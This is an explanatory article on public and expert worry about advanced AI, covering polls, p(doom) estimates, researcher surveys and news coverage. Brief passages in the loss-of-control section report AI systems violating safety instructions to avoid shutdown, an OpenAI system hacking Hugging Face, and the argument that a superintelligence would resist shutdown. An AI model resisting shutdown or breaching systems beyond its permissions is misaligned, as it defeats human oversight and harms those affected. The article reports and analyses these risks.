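# Public and professional anxiety about advanced AI

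## What people fear from advanced AI, and who is worried

Anxiety about advanced AI is worry about the harm that increasingly capable artificial intelligence may do, from job losses to human extinction. "Advanced AI" in this debate mostly means general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and their successors. The worry is common among the public and also exists among the engineers who build the technology. Polls can measure how many people say they are worried. They can't establish whether the danger is real or whether worrying helps or hinders the people trying to reduce it, though a headline about a frightened majority can seem to address these questions too.

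### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

The most ordinary fear is losing work. The share of US workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year to 27%, according to Gallup figures in Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with over 100 expert contributors, that some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could cut employment and wages significantly. Their evidence, which runs to December 2025, showed no effect on overall employment, but demand for beginners seemed to be falling in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

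The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that over 60% of the jobs people held in 2018 were new compared with 1945. It does not expect this pattern to repeat by itself, and warns that without investment in skills and labour-market institutions, AI may displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital. Some of the public's fear is also about society as a whole. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or of not having enough money themselves.

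Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of AI. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images. These harms are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common they are. Cyberattacks and weapons are the graver worries. In one competition, an AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons.

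Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The fear starts from how developers make these systems. They train a model on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour by hand, and they understand its inner workings poorly. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, from The Public's Radio, reports that some of those who fear the worst think the training methods behind today's models have made alignment harder.

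If alignment failed in a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, the system would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal, because it could achieve nothing while switched off. The people trying to stop it would be the weaker party. The argument does not assume that the AI is malicious. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the argument, as saying that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The paper also points to a slower route, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. In this case, several parts of society each move away from human influence, and the danger comes from how they interact, without any single system having to rebel. People who worry about either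 route speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

How close any of this is remains in dispute, and official assessments date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of losing control, though they were improving in relevant areas. By July, the United Nations panel was reporting that AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid shutdown, and that there were no reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems. OpenAI's systems then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. That intrusion falls well short of a system that nobody can control, but it makes the February judgment look dated. The two assessments are also less independent than they appear, because Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist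 and winner of the Turing Award, chaired the February review and co-chairs the panel, although each had dozens of other contributors. In the panel's press release (United Nations, 2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that such harm will occur, though readers can easily confuse the two.

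In the opinion column *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) argues that people who blindly believe warnings of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. His point about attention is fair, but it leaves open whether the extinction warnings are wrong.

### Four meanings of "AI anxiety"

Much of what is called AI anxiety is an attitude reported in a poll. In the Pew Research Center survey reported in TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 52% of US adults said they were "more concerned than excited" about AI. Their answer does not measure salience, which is survey researchers' term for how much an issue is on people's minds. Answers can also shift with framing, meaning which aspects of a subject a question emphasizes. A question that mentions medical research before unemployment may well get a calmer reply.

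In AI circles, a person's p(doom) is the probability they put on advanced AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Similar figures can refer to different risks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a list from Wikipedia that gives Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the risks, a 50% estimate for human extinction through loss of control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That need not mean extinction, and his figure includes the risk from people, organisations and states as well as from the model itself.

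Estimates also differ in their time spans and conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for a risk of extinction of about 50% with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. That condition matters because someone who gave even odds of a slowdown, and thought the danger negligible if it came, would put the overall risk at 35% (0.5 × 0.7). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that nobody has access to an objective probability of doom, but defends subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities.

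A distressed person may feel dread, sleep badly, or struggle to concentrate. Psychologists who study "AI anxiety" usually measure something milder. A common instrument is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, developed by Wang and Wang in 2019, on which people rate 21 statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 7, "strongly agree". The sample items in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, one for each of the scale's four parts, concern learning to use AI, the replacement of "someone's job", the fear that AI may make people dependent, and the scariness of humanoid machines. None of the four parts is devoted to human extinction, so a researcher who expects it could in principle score low. A person could also agree that AI will replace someone's job without being distressed about it, so the scale measures attitudes as well as feelings. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels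 Among Healthcare Professionals*, a review that pools studies using the scale, allows that the anxiety may have positive effects in some people.

A questionnaire of this kind cannot diagnose a clinical disorder. *Clinical learning experiences and artificial intelligence–related anxiety among midwifery students* states that the scale serves "solely to assess individuals' opinions and emotional responses". To diagnose an anxiety disorder, a clinician looks for persistent fear or worry that the patient struggles to control and that causes serious suffering or interferes with ordinary life. Burnout, a word that comes up often among people who work on AI risk, means lasting exhaustion and loss of motivation caused by work. It is not in itself a psychiatric diagnosis.

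Expressed concern about AI, estimates of catastrophic risk, distress about AI and clinical anxiety can each occur without the others, as an imaginary family shows. The mother tells a pollster that she is more concerned than excited about AI, but she has never estimated the risk and sleeps soundly. Her son works on alignment and puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, yet he is cheerful and more excited than concerned, because he thinks the future could be wonderful if catastrophe is avoided. Her daughter, an illustrator, likes the technology and finds talk of extinction silly, but she feels sick with worry whenever a client goes quiet. An uncle is in treatment for an anxiety disorder focused on his heart and hardly thinks about AI. A survey could count the mother as anxious about AI and miss the daughter.

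In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post that discusses the poll, describes the majority as "calmly assenting". The two figures are consistent with that description, but neither question measured how calm respondents were.

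### Who is worried, and since when

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than a split between the frightened and the unconcerned. Knowing what each group can observe firsthand also helps in tracing how worry spreads.

The general public knows AI largely from using it and from the news. The thousands of researchers who publish in the field know the technology from the inside, but many of them work on problems that have little to do with catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. The audience at the Harvard University event covered in the paper answered an adapted version of the question before the event,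 with a median of around 50%. They had chosen to attend a discussion of AI and existential risk, which probably explains much of the gap, though the wording also differed slightly and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff can see new models before the public does, and some fear the technology their salaries depend on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of ...". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this remark in support of halting the race to build superintelligence.

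Government evaluators test models on the public's behalf. The main example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which dates from November 2023 and describes itself as the largest government team researching AI safety and security. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and companies let it examine leading models before release. But the institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies train the top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot always tell what its staff are worried about.

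The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some of them work inside the frontier labs, so the groups overlap. Much of the community argues and publishes on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, which is named after effective altruism, a movement to do good using evidence and reasoning. According to the LessWrong post *There should be more AI safety hubs*, most of the talent is in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, and several of the hubs have shared offices. The post warns that too much concentration can lead to groupthink. One way this could happen is through an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices instead of acting on their own evidence. But the post adds that the British and Bay Area branches have already developed distinct identities and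 priorities, which encourages debate between them.

Even within one city, people who share this worry want different responses to it. Marketplace's *At this San Francisco picnic, people share their AI anxieties* (2026) describes a gathering halfway between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. At the picnic, Skye Gunasekaran, a researcher, called safety an engineering problem and put much of her hope in better cybersecurity. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, wanted advanced AI development to stop completely. Matthew Khoriaty favoured heavy regulation, with companies liable for harm as if they were "managing dangerous animals".

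In April 2022, a post known as "Death with Dignity" marked a pessimistic turn on LessWrong. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4, according to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). That May, hundreds of prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to SmarterArticles, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned on 8 September 2026, and the alarm reached the wider public that month.

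Judging how large the danger from advanced AI is requires evidence about what the systems can do and how often they act against their developers' wishes. The spread of the worry from a forum to the front pages is not such evidence, because people can adopt or dismiss a fear for reasons unrelated to how AI systems behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI.

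## What polls show about worry among the public and AI researchers

The clearest record of how American opinion on AI has moved comes from a question that the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked every year since 2021. Respondents say whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results, as percentages of US adults:

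| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In 2021, Pew used slightly different wording, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they do. The change in wording probably mattered little, because concern moved by only one point when Pew adopted the present version, and the later 14-point jump came between two surveys that used the same question.

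Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rises from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it falls from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Young adults are no longer the least worried age group. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, also found that Americans had become less positive about AI, young adults most of all.

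Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on employment. In June 2026, 71% of Pew's respondents thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Among under-30s, the share expecting fewer rose from 61% to 73%. People tend to be less worried about their own jobs than about the country's. In a late-2024 survey of 1,110 US adults covered in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 72% were not concerned that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, although the sample was of all adults, many of whom don't work.

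### How much of a change is chance

Pew estimates the views of more than 250 million adults by surveying a few thousand, so its results vary slightly depending on who is sampled. The margin of error describes how large that variation tends to be. For the 2026 survey of 3,488 people, the margin is 1.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. This means that if Pew repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 1.8 points of the figure it would get by asking everyone.

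Concern stood at 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, a difference too small to show that it rose. The 2026 poll had a sample of 3,488 and a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew interviewed 5,023 people in 2025, and margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the 2025 margin should be about 1.8 × √(3,488 ÷ 5,023), or 1.5 points. Both results can be off, possibly in opposite directions, so the margin on the difference between them is √(1.8² + 1.5²), or about 2.3 points, which is more than the two-point rise. Concern may have grown, but a population whose views had not changed could easily have produced these results. Rounding adds to the doubt, because 50% and 52% could stand for 50.4% and 51.6%.

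Sampling error cannot explain the 15-point rise in concern since 2021. Even if the margin of error in 2021 had been as wide as three points, the margin on the difference would be about 3.5 points. Results for a single age group have wider margins because they rest on fewer people, so the eight-point rise among under-30s in the last year is less certain than the same rise in the whole sample would be. Their 24-point rise since 2021 is still too large to be explained by sampling error.

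A poll's margin of error accounts only for chance in who is sampled. It leaves out the effects of question wording and of people refusing to take part, which can be larger.

### Polls from September 2026

Pew's latest survey ended in June, before the public alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

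Many Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the alarm, so the alarm alone doesn't explain the 64%. In February, roughly two-thirds of Pew's respondents said so, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that 71% said the same in a spring poll by the Economist and YouGov. The pollsters use different samples and answer options, so the seven-point gap between 71% and 64% means little and doesn't show that worry fell.

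A better test is a question that the same pollster asked before and after 8 September. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a Reuters report, states that in a poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If August's margin was similar, the margin on the difference is about four points, so the "new high" may be noise.

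Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). On this measure, opinion worsened well before the alarm and hardly changed during it. That is plausible if hearing that AI might kill everyone doesn't change people's views of how it affects their daily lives.

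YouGov found more change in opinion. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports its poll with the Economist of 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published by YouGov's British branch the same month, reports that worry was growing in Britain too.

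The party gap on extinction is fairly new. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was still about the same, at 44%, among conservatives. These polls were three years apart, so they can't show exactly when the gap opened, and there is evidence that the parties began to diverge before September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans between late 2024 and August 2026. Overall confidence barely changed, ending at 46%, so the total alone would not have shown these opposite shifts.

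Several pollsters asked about catastrophe directly. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, in which 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Voters differed less by party on this question, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate chance. Landymore's headline goes beyond the poll, which asked how likely people thought destruction was, not how frightened they were. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

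### How wording changes the answer

Polls on extinction go back to at least April 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race. YouGov (2023) asked another 1,989 the same question that November. In March 2026, for *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI. Goddard (2026) gives Politico's exact figure for September in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

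| When | Reported by | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% |
| Late 2024 | MarketingProfs | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% |
| October 2025 | SmarterArticles | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
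| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| September 2026 | Goddard | A real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Across these polls, fear of extinction falls, jumps, falls again and then rises sharply. Differences in question wording probably explain much of that movement. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should expect "a technology" to end the human race as expect AI to do so. Yet the March 2026 figure for "a technology" is 12 points lower than the share who had called destruction by AI likely five months earlier. Opinion could have changed in between, but the difference in wording seems the simpler explanation.

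It is also easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" something than that it "will cause the end of" it, because the first claim is much weaker. "Concerned" is ambiguous too, since respondents may take it as a question about how bad extinction would be or about how probable it is. Politico's question avoids this problem by asking about the chance, although respondents may disagree about whether 5% counts as "moderate".

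The answer options can change a poll's result as much as the question does. Landymore reports that 48% of Politico's respondents agreed that AI was now so advanced that development should pause outright. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. Some people who agree to a pause evidently prefer a milder option when a poll offers one. The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked people to choose between safe development and a lead over other countries, and 73% put safety first. Goddard, citing Politico, describes Americans as divided over whether to slow down if it might mean falling behind, wording that reminds people of the drawback.

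Another difficulty is that the interviewer raised the subject in every case, and people readily agree that many things are concerning. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, roughly twice as many as feared for the human race. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Because 8 in 10 respondents called both goals highly important, the poll can't show which of the two they would give up.

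A question that forces a choice is more informative on this point. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents harming humanity on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed for its story on the poll, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone, and said he didn't know how it would all turn out. A pollster who asked him about extinction might record him as concerned, even though he worries most about jobs.

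Measuring salience requires a different kind of question, usually one that asks respondents to name the most important problem facing the country without offering a list. The closest measure in the September polls is from Reuters/Ipsos, which found that 69% of respondents had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. But people can follow a story closely for a week and still base their vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

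In a conversation hosted by The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs said he feared it would take a crisis to make AI a salient issue. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's political polling, compared AI with abortion. Americans had long opposed ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but until the court overturned it, polls gave little warning of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. If AI follows the same pattern, the large majority concerned about it may have little political effect for years and then suddenly have a great deal.

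The term "AI" means different things to different respondents. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that answers depend heavily on how AI is used. People are more supportive when AI assists human skill, as in medical diagnosis, and warier when it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. Yet nearly 40% of the studies asked about AI in general, and almost none asked about artificial general intelligence, the human-level or stronger systems at the centre of the debate about extinction. About 28% of the papers covered the United States, almost three times the share of any other country.

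### What AI researchers say

AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. The Next Web reports that in a 2024 Pew survey, 17% of the American public thought AI would have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of experts. The gap was wider for AI's effect on how people do their jobs, which 23% of the public and 73% of experts expected to be positive.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. The public was more likely than the scientists to be sceptical of AI or to have no clear view.

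O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a larger survey and compared the answers with earlier polls of the British public. Of the 4,260 researchers in their final sample, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. The two groups disagreed mainly about how much good AI will do. When they chose harms from a list, both had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

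The researchers also answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 replies by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% wrote about alignment and control, for example about trusting AI with high-stakes decisions without knowing whether its aims match ours. Because a reply could count in more than one category, at most 7% raised either of these last two worries.

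The 3% figure seems hard to reconcile with the best-known survey of the field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 5% median for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment comes from this survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the mean answer to the same question was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures, which raise a mean but barely affect a median.

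The two results are compatible because the 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is the median probability that respondents assigned to an event. A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is almost certain to spread a lot of misinformation during elections. She may well name misinformation as her greatest worry, because it is already happening. She would be among the 97% in one survey and at the median in the other.

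O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety community's emphasis on speculative, long-term risks. The figure is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't show that the others think the risk is negligible, because they were not asked about that. Their criticism of Grace and colleagues has some merit. Asking for a probability of extinction prompts respondents to think about extinction, and it treats people who build AI as though they could forecast its effects. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting.

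The timing in such forecasts is extremely sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the answers should be close, but the researchers as a group gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

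Estimates also depended on whether respondents were given a probability, such as 50%, and asked for a date, or given a date and asked for the probability. On the questions about tasks, those who supplied dates put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the estimates of those who supplied probabilities reached 50% at 34 years.

The estimates of extinction risk were steadier. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the survey had three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, one of which covered only the next hundred years. Each respondent who reached the question saw one version at random. The medians were 5% or 10%. This is somewhat reassuring, but all three versions asked for the probability of the same kind of catastrophe, so comparing them can't show how raising the subject affects respondents. Grace also acknowledges that people with little practice in estimating probabilities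 may write 5% when they mean something far smaller.

Most of the researchers surveyed (68%) thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. More than half of all respondents also thought that substantial or extreme concern was warranted about misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, so the same people often worry about both extinction and present harms.

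These answers are now dated. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, and the field has changed far more since. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote the *FAQ* in October 2025. O’Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026, but their respondents had answered in June and July 2024. None of these surveys can show how researchers reacted to the events of September 2026.

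Severin Field's 2025 survey of why experts disagree about the danger suggests that they do so partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. In his sample, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI has reason to resist shutdown and seek power almost whatever its goal. If everyone answered both questions, at least 57% of the sample (78 − 21) agreed that researchers should be concerned but had not heard the term for one of the main arguments for concern. Some may have known the idea by another name. Still, it would be rash to assume that an expert's p(doom), high or low, comes from having studied the case for and against.

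### Researchers who do not answer

Most researchers don't respond to these surveys. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people and heard from 15% of those it contacted. If the people who reply are more worried than those who don't, the medians will be too high.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of the questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If many other sceptics did the same, the survey missed people who would have lowered its estimates.

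Grace replies to this objection in the *FAQ*. She is defending her own survey, but most of her points can be checked. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction first came up on the third page. Around 95% of the people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit partway through in protest. AI Impacts also spent about $100,000 paying respondents, which should attract people with no strong feelings about the subject.

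Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Campaigners who rushed to take part can't have produced that figure, because they would not have said they had thought so little about the issue.

Sceptics may also have skewed the results by declining to answer. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace estimates that up to 10% of non-respondents may have refused because of their opinions, though she thinks this unlikely. Suppose 10% did, that all of them would have put the risk below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The refusers would then make up 8.5% of everyone contacted (10% of the 85% who did not reply). If they had answered, the new median would fall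 at about the 45th percentile of the existing answers to the question on extinction or disempowerment, which Grace reports is still 5%. The median would drop only if there were more refusers, or if the people who never opened the email were also less worried than those who did.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is more exposed to this problem. They emailed 99,516 authors, offered no payment, and report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. The higher figure counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower one counts only the 4,260 included in the analysis, or 4.3%. The direction of any bias is harder to guess here. An invitation from a department that studies science and society may appeal to researchers who already care about misinformation and inequality, and they might be less inclined to name extinction as their greatest fear. But it might equally appeal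 to people with any strong worry about AI.

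## How news coverage and arguments change public worry

Before a news story can add to public worry about AI, people have to come across it, pay attention to it and accept at least part of it. For the worry to show up in a poll, it also has to last until the poll is taken. Researchers can measure exposure by counting what newspapers publish, and acceptance by showing people a text and questioning them straight afterwards. They have less evidence on whether people pay attention, and least on whether the worry lasts. They also have much more data on what people think about AI than on what led them to think it. Of the 251 studies of public attitudes that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% relied on surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and only 3.2% analysed the news.

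### What AI news contains

Journalists hear opposite complaints about their coverage of AI. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes computer scientists who privately object to negative stories too focused on "killer robots", while the article itself criticizes the press for hyping AI.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched 42,853 English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 for mentions of harm. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that named a negative effect of AI (16,312, from 27 countries) and to summarise each effect. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries into categories by hand, and the model sorted the rest. About half of the 16,312 articles described societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% described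 legal ones, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Cognitive risks, such as overreliance on AI, appeared in 14.2%. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%, even though the category also included loss of control that leads to war.

That 7.2% comes to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. The figure is rough because GPT-4o put about 15% of the hand-sorted summaries into a plainly wrong category, and errors at that rate could distort a small share. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph in the business section. Still, the undercount would have to be enormous for coverage of extinction to have rivalled coverage of jobs or disinformation in those years.

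The tone of the news depends heavily on where it appears. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two AI models to assess each article's tone and identify its moral, the lesson a reader would draw from it. North American stories put more emphasis on risk, greed, exploitation and bias, and less on progress and cooperation. An estimated 33.1% of them were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But among North American articles that mentioned AI only in passing or not at all, 40.8% were negative. When Piper and Pearman took tone into account, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points. The gloom in North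 American reporting on AI therefore seems to come largely from the negative tone of North American reporting in general.

More recent counts found more positive coverage than negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3% were positive and 5.1% negative, with the rest neutral. Researchers hand-coded 498 articles from 2025 for Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), and rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. These counts don't show that news became more positive after 2024, because a bare headline often has no tone to code, and the Danish articles were about AI in companies, where extinction rarely comes up. Tone also varies with whom journalists quote. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of 208 articles in three leading US newspapers from the year before generative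 AI took off, found a cautious tone overall, but a more positive one when the only people discussing an AI tool were its own developers or vendors.

Fear of losing control of AI was in the news long before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage that found growing concern about control alongside hopes for healthcare. ChatGPT brought far more coverage, but extinction did not dominate it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks increased more from January 2023 than those about long-term risks, and that most articles made no central argument about risk.

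Discussion of existential risk from AI seems to have faded after the open letter and the extinction statement of spring 2023. In the EA Forum post *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson complained that the topic had mostly dropped out of major media. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, described how people had moved on and begun using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. The subject was back by 9 September 2026, when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. These are observers' impressions. The article counts above end before 2026, so they can't confirm the fading or measure the return.

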